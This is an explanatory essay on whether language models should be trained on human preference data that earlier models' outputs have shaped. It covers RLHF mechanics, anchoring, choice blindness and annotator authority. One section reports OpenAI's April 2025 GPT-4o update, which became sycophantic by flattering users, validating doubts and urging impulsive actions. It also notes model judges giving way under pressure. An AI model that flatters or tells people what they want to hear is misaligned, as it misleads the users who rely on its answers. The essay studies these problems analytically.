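# Should AI be trained on preferences its own outputs have shaped?

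## How a model's outputs return as training preferences

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which the developer uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to change what the model writes. Some judgements come from annotators, whom developers pay to compare or rate outputs, and others from users who press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two replies. Preference data is the record of which outputs these people chose or rated higher.

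When developers first applied the method to language models, the people doing the judging had little experience of chatbots. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. By September 2026 it had more than 900 million users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report on the contractors who review its replies. An annotator who starts work today may well have read hundreds of model-written answers already, and these may have influenced what the annotator likes or expects in an answer. A shaped preference is one that would have been different if the person had not seen the outputs of earlier models. Training new models on shaped preferences closes a feedback loop in which models change what people prefer and those preferences then change the next models.

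Does a preference shaped by a model's outputs still give a developer a reason to train on it? This is a question about the preference's normative authority, or whether it gives others a reason to act on it, which is separate from how strong or common it is. A developer might learn that four in five annotators prefer answers in bullet points and still wonder whether to train a model to use them, if people learned to expect them from earlier chatbots.

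The worry resembles a better-known one about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers train models repeatedly on model-written text. The usual protection against collapse is to filter out machine text and mix in fresh human data. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that this protection fails when models have already influenced the judgement of the people who produce the data, because human data helps only if human behaviour is independent of the models. Their article proposes a research programme and reports no new measurements. They concede that most existing studies examine what people report or intend, and that few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter.

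### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method for training a model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a model to follow instructions. Next, people compare that model's answers, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. Finally, the first model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When several annotators have judged the same answers, the developer also has to combine their judgments, for instance by majority rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step.

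In Project Lily, the OpenAI programme that Cox describes, a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". What seems natural to readers depends partly on what they are used to reading, so even a contractor who follows the guide may apply a standard shaped partly by earlier chatbots' writing.

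Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three in four annotators will choose A. During training, each choice carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.29 for A and 1.39 for B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. For a pair that many people judge, the penalty is lowest when the predicted share matches the actual one. If the share choosing A rose to nine in ten, the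 best-fitting gap between the scores would double from about 1.1 to 2.2, whether the annotators who switched to A had found a good reason or had merely grown used to answers of that kind.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes no prediction, so the data can rank A above B without establishing that A is any good. Lambert makes the same point about annotation generally, noting that the chosen answer is the better of those on the screen and that all of them may be wrong. The choice of which answers to show therefore matters a good deal. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because answers differ from model to model and comparisons transfer imperfectly between them. Under this practice, annotators mostly choose between model answers and can seldom say that they would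 have preferred an answer from a person.

A popular variant, direct preference optimization, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It uses the same kind of data, so the same questions about where the preferences came from apply to it.

Preference training is only one part of how developers build models. For mathematics and much programming, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check, without relying on human preferences. Lambert says preference training mainly governs style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to specify. Developers also have models do some of the comparing, which costs far less than using people. Lambert reports that academic work finds the results comparable to those from human data, but that leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive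 advantage, and that outsiders do not know what mix of the two the companies use. Using model judges may not avoid the problem, since a judge that has gone through preference training already reflects earlier human preferences.

### When user ratings entered training: GPT-4o in April 2025

Users supply preferences too. Many applications ask them to rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or to choose the better of two replies. Companies train on the ratings from some applications and use those from others only to compare models.

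OpenAI has publicly described one case in which it trained a model on preferences that the model's own outputs had shaped. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

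In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weights on those signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried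 it seemed to like it.

OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that user ratings were used to train a very widely used model. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings mattered, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and the same update included changes to memory and data freshness. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT had shaped anyone's preferences, since people enjoyed flattery long before chatbots. Testing whether earlier versions of ChatGPT had made users want more of it would require comparing long-standing users with new ones, and OpenAI reported no such comparison.

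### Four routes into the data

Earlier outputs can affect preference data in at least four ways, which call for different remedies and raise different questions about authority.

Some labelling tools show annotators a model's proposed label while they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that crowdworkers took such suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for a value or answer people have already seen to influence their next judgement. It can affect someone who has never used a chatbot, and it may not last beyond the task.

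**Long personal use.** Even when the screen shows no suggestion, years of using models may have shaped an annotator's preferences. This could happen through habituation, in which repeated exposure changes what a person likes, wants or notices, or through ordinary learning. The job adds to the exposure because annotators spend their working hours reading model outputs. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as one of the field's open questions.

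**Delegated labelling.** An annotator may hand the task to a model. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that colleagues had lost their places for using AI this way. Mercor, which supplies such workers, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

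Firm figures for preference labelling are scarce, but some exist for written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model-written responses. The true rate of contamination could be higher, because more experienced researchers noticed it more often. Choosing between A and B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers may be less tempted to delegate it to a model. But the Project Lily contractors must also write a critique of each reply, which is closer to the tasks in the survey.

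**Wider change in taste and language.** Models can also change the culture that shapes everyone's preferences, including those of people who never use models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and in podcast speech. These changes in vocabulary don't show that people now want different answers. But if tastes do change too, a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring annotators who don't use chatbots, because those annotators read the same articles and hear the same podcasts as everyone else.

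*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) mentions delegated labelling and the influence of annotators' own AI use together, as two sources of feedback loops, but they pose different problems for a developer. A ban on AI at work addresses delegation, at least where the company can enforce it, but doesn't change tastes that annotators acquired before they started the job. Enforcement may also get harder. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors look for repetitive words, chatbot-like punctuation and suspiciously quick work, and are told not to trust detection software. If more people come to write like chatbots of their own accord, the first two signs will be weaker evidence of AI use.

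### Four annotators, one choice

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. Four annotators compare two answers to a user who asked whether it is safe to eat rice left out overnight. Answer A opens with a friendly sentence, puts its advice under bold headings and cites two food-safety agencies. Answer B gives the same advice in one plain paragraph, without sources. All four choose A.

Ana chooses the answer for its citations. She used to take answers on trust, until a model she was studying with kept referring her to the original documents and she discovered how often confident summaries got them wrong. She now checks sources routinely and prefers answers that make this easy. The model helped shape this preference, and she can explain what is good about it.

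Ben's screen showed "Suggested choice: A" before he had read either answer. He had no settled view about citations or headings, and without the suggestion he might have chosen B.

Chloe has talked to chatbots every day for two years. At first, their cheerful openings and their headings above three lines of text irritated her. Now she likes this style and plain paragraphs look unfinished to her, though she would struggle to explain what headings add to a short answer about rice.

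Dev has only ever been offered model-written answers, at work and at home, and he no longer wants anything else. He dismisses Answer B because it reads a little like a note from a neighbour who cooks. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it in response to which options are available. Dev's preference may be adaptive, but his ratings would not show this, because a model wrote both of the answers he is comparing.

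None of the four characters represents delegated labelling, in which an annotator passes the task to a model and the model's choice is recorded under the annotator's name. A developer who wanted human preferences has a straightforward reason to discard that record. In the cases of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, a person made the choice, and it is harder to decide whether the developer should act on it.

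The preference data contains four identical entries, each recording that A was chosen over B for this prompt. Training on those entries raises the score of answers like A, but A had the citations, the headings and the friendly opening, so these four choices alone don't show which feature led people to choose A. Written critiques would help somewhat, because Ana would mention the sources and Chloe probably would not. They would help less with Ben, who could easily come up with a reason for choosing A after the suggestion had already influenced him.

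## What gives an annotator's preference its authority

Whether a developer should act on Chloe's preference for headings depends on why her preference mattered in the first place. Preferences can have authority for different reasons. A court listens to a witness because she saw what happened, and it should give her testimony less weight once it learns that someone coached her. An election official counts a badly informed citizen's vote in full because the right to vote doesn't depend on being informed. Anyone who claims that a preference has lost its authority because a model shaped it must therefore explain what the authority rested on and how the shaping damaged that basis.

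### Three roles for annotators

Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, give evidence about some matter, or hold authority as representatives of the wider population. Coyne does not discuss annotators whose preferences earlier models have shaped, but the implications for them differ by role.

An annotator who extends the designers' judgement tries to answer as they would. If they think she has decided a case wrongly, they have no reason to defer to her. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

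In this role, a label is faulty only if it differs from the designers' view. If the designers want headings, two years of using chatbots may have made Chloe a better annotator. Even Ben's label is acceptable if the suggestion on his screen matched what the designers would have chosen.

That standard gives no answer where the designers have no view. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not settle how to trade one off against the other, so annotators have to interpret them case by case. An annotator who fills such a gap with a habit picked up from earlier chatbots does not contradict any decision the designers made. The designers also use chatbots, which may have changed their own tastes. Coyne's main reason for deferring to them on matters of style still holds, because it rests on the company's property rights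 and its interest in how its product speaks to people, not on the designers having unusually good taste.

Annotators who provide evidence can give designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether an answer states a drug dose correctly, or a community's beliefs or preferences, such as whether people would find a song lyric offensive. A developer who wants facts should look for expertise, while one who wants a community's view needs either a representative sample or people who are good at judging what others think.

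On questions of fact, shaping does damage when it makes annotators less accurate or less independent of one another. Independence matters because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent annotators is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. If all 25 follow a single suggestion that is right 70% of the time, each is as accurate as before, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. Shaping can also improve the evidence. Ana's dealings with a model taught her to check sources, which should make her a better judge of whether a citation supports an answer.

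Other kinds of exposure can be just as hard to interpret. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, and those with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings. They may have learned to spot dangers that others miss, or become too quick to see danger. The correlation fits either explanation, and a developer looking for evidence of harm would need to know which was true.

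AI outputs can shape annotators' preferences without making them worse evidence of a community's preferences, as long as the outputs have affected everyone alike. If half the public has come to like headings through using chatbots, a sample in which half the annotators like headings for the same reason is accurate. The evidence becomes misleading when annotators have changed more than the public, which could easily happen because they read model outputs for a living. If 80% of annotators like headings, the developer will overestimate how many members of the public do, even though every annotator reported a real preference.

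In Coyne's remaining role, annotators have practical authority, meaning that their decision is itself a reason for the developer to act, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator doesn't have this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to let them decide. Coyne recommends this arrangement for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

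A mistaken decision by such a group still binds the developer, just as a foolish vote still counts. But influence by the developer undermines the group's authority. According to Coyne, a developer suppresses the independence that authority depends on if it picks annotators who agree with it, calibrates them with its own worked examples or overrides them when they deviate. If so, it should also matter whose model shaped an annotator's preferences. A habit picked up from a company's own chatbot gives that company some influence over the people who are supposed to bind it, while the same habit learned from a rival's chatbot does not. The source would make no difference for an annotator who is giving evidence.

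Influence alone can't disqualify a preference. Governments run schools and argue for their policies, and the citizens they persuade can still vote. A more plausible rule would exclude preferences shaped by influence that people don't notice or that a company steers to its own advantage, but allow those shaped by arguments people can examine and answer. A taste for headings that users acquire through exposure is a borderline case, since users may not notice it forming and the company may never have intended it.

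Developers can combine some of these roles. A jury has authority partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because a court draws its members at random. But a group can't represent the public independently while also copying the designers' wishes. Developers' instructions often leave the annotators' role unclear. Coyne notes that OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. One annotator may then apply company policy while another gives her own opinion, so the same influence from AI outputs could spoil some labels in a dataset and leave others as good as before. The confusion can also benefit a company, which, Coyne warns, may present its own decisions as the verdict of experts or the public and so appear to shed responsibility for them.

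### When the aim is to serve the user

Coyne mentions customers' preferences only as something annotators might know about. But users' preferences count for a more direct reason, since giving people what they want is part of serving them well. If a user prefers short answers, her preference counts because she will read them, even if she is no expert on length and represents nobody else. The preferences annotators express at work don't count for this reason, except as a guide to what users want.

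Whether shaping defeats this reason depends on what well-being consists in. If it consists in enjoyment, then how much Chloe enjoys headings matters, not how she came to enjoy them. If it consists in things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge or friendship, then her preferences were only ever a rough guide to her good, and a model could make them a better or worse guide. The answer is less obvious if well-being consists in getting what one desires, as desire theories hold.

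Most defenders of desire theories don't count every desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. People may also lack a desire for something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it. Philosophers therefore tend to look to idealized desires, the ones a person would have if she knew what each option was like. In John Stuart Mill's version, one thing is better for a person than another if she prefers it, moral considerations aside, when fully acquainted with both.

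Dev, whose preference may be adaptive, fails Mill's test because he has never tried the alternative. Chloe may well pass it. She read plain paragraphs long before she used a chatbot, and she might still prefer headings however much she learned about how her taste changed. But a user who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 might stop enjoying it after learning that the model flattered other people just as readily. Idealizing a preference removes the effects of ignorance, which may or may not include the effects of exposure to models.

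The philosopher David Enoch objects that desire theorists are not entitled to this correction. In a comparison Sobel quotes, Enoch points out that people keep a watch's batteries charged because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and fresh batteries could not improve it. Similarly, if desires make things good for us, there seems to be nothing that better-informed desires could be more right about. A theorist who still prefers them must be relying on some further standard of what is good, which a desire theory was supposed to do without.

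Sobel replies that there are facts to get right, but they are about what the options are like, not about their value. A tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best may have her clear her palate between flavours, and may change the order in case the taste of toothpaste affected the first one. The tester needn't know in advance which flavour should win. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option as it is.

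This reply seems to work for ignorance. It helps less with habituation, since nobody can undo the effect of reading chatbot prose every day for two years. Sobel acknowledges a related problem, which he had raised in earlier work. A person who has had many kisses can no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Likewise, nobody can know both how chatbot prose reads to a regular user and how plain prose reads to someone who has never met a chatbot. A developer who wants to count only idealized preferences has to decide which reader's experience to use, and requiring full information doesn't settle that choice.

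### Does the label express a preference at all?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labels often don't record anything the annotator thinks or wants, contrary to what this discussion has assumed so far. It places responses on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which people give when they have no view but the task requires an answer. In the middle are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever features stand out, and which carry some information. At the other end are genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable over time and across wordings. The paper also allows for plain errors, such as misreading the task. The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

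Ghafouri and colleagues' diagnostic tests all check for consistency. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare a person's responses to different questions about the same value. They acknowledge that such tests miss an important problem, since two annotators may both be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

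Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' replies, and some scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

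These numbers do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified the cases by reading them, and assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a reply to a greeting. Their finding that every inconsistency over greetings and thanks was a non-attitude nearly follows from that assumption.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset that Li and colleagues built. For the three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 36% of paired scores were inconsistent,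 but this figure includes four pairs of prompts that they thought people should rate differently.

When the researchers filtered out the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. The appendix gives a different count. In repeated samples of five annotators, verdicts flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

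A more serious difficulty is that the analysis measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, not by whether they rate the same prompt differently. For each person and theme, Li and colleagues divided the variance of these ratings by the variance they would expect in a random set of the same person's ratings. But they deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to harmful. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 as they become more dangerous, and another rates them at 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. The variances are 450 and 2. If a random set of either person's ratings would have a variance of 600, their inconsistency ratios are 0.75 and about 0.003. The annotator with the higher ratio distinguished a worried question from a dangerous one, while the other may have reacted only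 to the topic. Removing people like the first annotator could change many verdicts without removing any non-attitudes.

The 18.6% figure therefore supports the claim that verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps more strongly than the claim that the excluded annotators had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### No preference, or a hard question?

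Studies of a moral choice offer better evidence on repeated judgements. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, and 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar pattern among 404 people, who changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Answers were slightly less stable when people deliberated longer, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

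We would expect this from people who have values but find some choices close. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person whose scores for two options are almost equal will choose each about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A three times in four may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But the formula gives the same 50% for a person torn between two things she cares about and for a person who cares about neither and picks at random. To tell them apart, a developer would have to look at easier comparisons of the same kind, where the first person should choose consistently and the second should not. By that test, the kidney participants had preferences. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting look more like a non-attitude, since it is hard to see what was difficult about rating it.

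Survey researchers have argued since Converse about why people answer the same question inconsistently. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the main earlier study and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind, in which case each answer can express something real even when the answers differ. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, a Harvard paper, describes the source of the instability as a long-open question. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, the researchers tested both missing preferences and faulty questions as explanations and found neither adequate.

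Even repeated choices may not reveal why someone changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they thought. A single label reveals even less because it may rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out.

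Consistency doesn't rule out shaping either. Chloe would probably pass the test, because her habit would lead her to choose headings every time. Ben might well fail it, because his choice depended on a suggestion that may not be there next time. Annotators with no settled view seem the most likely to accept a suggested answer, and if a developer showed them all the same suggestion, their labels would agree and look reliable.

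## Anchoring: when a label follows what the model suggested

Ben saw "Suggested choice: A" before he read either answer about the rice, and he chose A. The suggestion may have changed only his label, if he still thinks B reads better but clicked A because it was suggested and he saw no reason to object. It may have changed his belief about the answers, for instance by making him assume that someone had already checked A's advice. Or it may have changed his preference, so that next week, with no suggestion shown, he picks the answer with headings because he now likes them.

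If only the label changed, the data records the model's suggestion under Ben's name rather than his own preference. If his belief changed, the label is about as good as the grounds for the suggestion. The harder question of whether a preference's origin matters arises only if his preference changed. To find out which of these happened, the developer would have to ask Ben what he believes about each answer and later show him similar pairs without a suggestion.

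The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a model's suggestion usually carries some relevant information, so a person who follows it may be taking reasonable advice.

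### What happens to labels when people see suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations about health and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written 20 labels for the themes in these conversations, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Five crowdworkers read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

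A control group worked without help. The other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, either in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", in the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

In the control group, which saw no suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. In the groups that saw its suggestions, the majority applied between 81% and 87%, even when the screen identified the source as AI. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% in the control group to a high of 38% in the group that saw highlighted labels. The suggestions would have changed what a reader concluded about New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination in the control group,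 with four quotes, but tied for second place with 19 in the group that saw text suggestions.

Suggestions also raised the models' test scores. Researchers often score a model by comparing its labels with people's, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also applied, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

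Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes, and people who haven't seen its suggestions apply the label to 10, including six of the model's 20. Precision is 6/20, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.4. Now suppose that people who have seen the suggestions apply the label to 18 quotes, including 16 of the model's 20. Precision is 16/20, recall is 16/18, and F1 is about 0.84, more than double the first score, although the model's labels are the same.

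Schroeder and colleagues used a weighted version of F1, which rose in much the same way. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest gain was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. The higher scores came from comparing the models with labels that their own suggestions had influenced.

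Many of the crowdworkers probably came to think that the suggested labels fitted, and they don't seem to have been clicking through as fast as they could. On average, they rated the suggestions between somewhat and generally accurate, and those in the New York study who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may explain part of the difference.

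Some may have been right, since it is easy to miss one of 20 labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project that showed people the model's output only after they had judged for themselves, the output included labels that annotators had overlooked. One was "vegetarian", for an Italian speaker's complaint that something did not look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so their F1 scores can't distinguish corrections like this from deference to the model.

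The experiment also did not test the third possibility, a changed preference. The crowdworkers were deciding what a quote was about, not which of two texts they liked better, and the researchers did not ask them to label further quotes without help. Ben might resist a suggestion more strongly when it concerns his own taste, or he might resist it less because nothing could prove it wrong.

### Verdicts and evidence

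Researchers can check whether a suggestion helped when the question is factual. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked crowdworkers to verify sentences from replies by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web and reached a verdict on each sentence. The analysis focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups of crowdworkers, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

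People who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were accurate 86% of the time when it was right, compared with 71% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, who were accurate about 62% of the time, even though the instructions included several warnings that the AI could mislead them. People who saw only the search results and quotations from sources did better than those working alone when the fact-checker was right (79%), and no worse when it was wrong (64%).

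Practice didn't protect people from bad verdicts. By a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool had improved their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

These results suggest that the kind of help a developer shows annotators matters as much as whether it shows any. If Ben's screen had quoted each cited passage, he could have used the quotations to judge the answers. Instead, it showed "Suggested choice: A", a conclusion with nothing to check it against. A developer who wants evidence from annotators therefore has more reason to discount a label that followed a suggested choice than one that followed a quotation.

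Developers already use such help when they collect preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how one preference dataset was built, reports that people and language models working together produced better data than people working without such tools, particularly on objective tasks. This finding supports letting an annotator look up a safe storage time for rice much more strongly than it supports telling her which answer sounds friendlier.

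### Defending an answer one rejected

A developer might try to learn Ben's reasons by asking him. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far people's explanations can be trusted, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. The experimenter lets someone choose between two items, secretly swaps the chosen item for the rejected one, and asks the person to explain the choice. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

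Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. After half of these choices, Wu showed them the chosen reply again on another page and asked what made it better. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

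Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. One participant had chosen a reply that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The rest of the results make people look less gullible than the 91% figure does. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on the content of the swapped reply. Another 69 described the reply the participant had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen, and 71 were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). Some participants may have written from memory, without rereading. Others may have noticed the swap but not reported it, since nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

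Of the 50 workers, 39 reported none of their four swaps, which is enough to show that unreported swaps are common among such workers. But the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that went unreported, but this treats the 200 trials as independent, when each person contributed four and 11 people made all 18 detections.

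The deceptive display also can't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because each swap came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation tool would already have saved the label. It tests whether people trust a page that tells them what they chose, and whether their explanations reveal a mismatch. Wu also acknowledges that professional tools often keep both replies visible, which would make a swap easier to notice. The 91% is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. But the 42 explanations that fitted only the rejected reply are a good reason not to rely on Ben's written critique to tell whether the suggestion influenced him.

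Choice blindness may also change the preference itself. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If the same happens with chatbot replies, telling Ben that he prefers headings could help make him prefer them. But those experiments misled people about choices they had already made, whereas Ben saw the advice before he chose. Wu also didn't ask participants to compare the replies again.

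Replacing the annotators with models would not remove the problem. Wu also tested 15 models as judges. When he calmly misinformed them about which reply they had picked, nine accepted the error in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When he said outright that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave way in 91% of trials.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can hide

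In a separate experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He took a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, reversed a share of the labels at random, and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result. He then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, on comparisons he had not altered. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

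Pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, barely reflected the damage. It is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If nine in ten annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is about 2.2. If a random fifth of the labels are then reversed, the share recorded as choosing A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the best-fitting gap falls to about 1.05. But A has the higher score in both cases, so the pair still counts as correct in pairwise accuracy.

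A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the final model worse, so Wu also tested how well the reward models could pick good replies. Another model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the best reply to each prompt. A reward model trained on clean labels then judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels were no better than chance. Even then, the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

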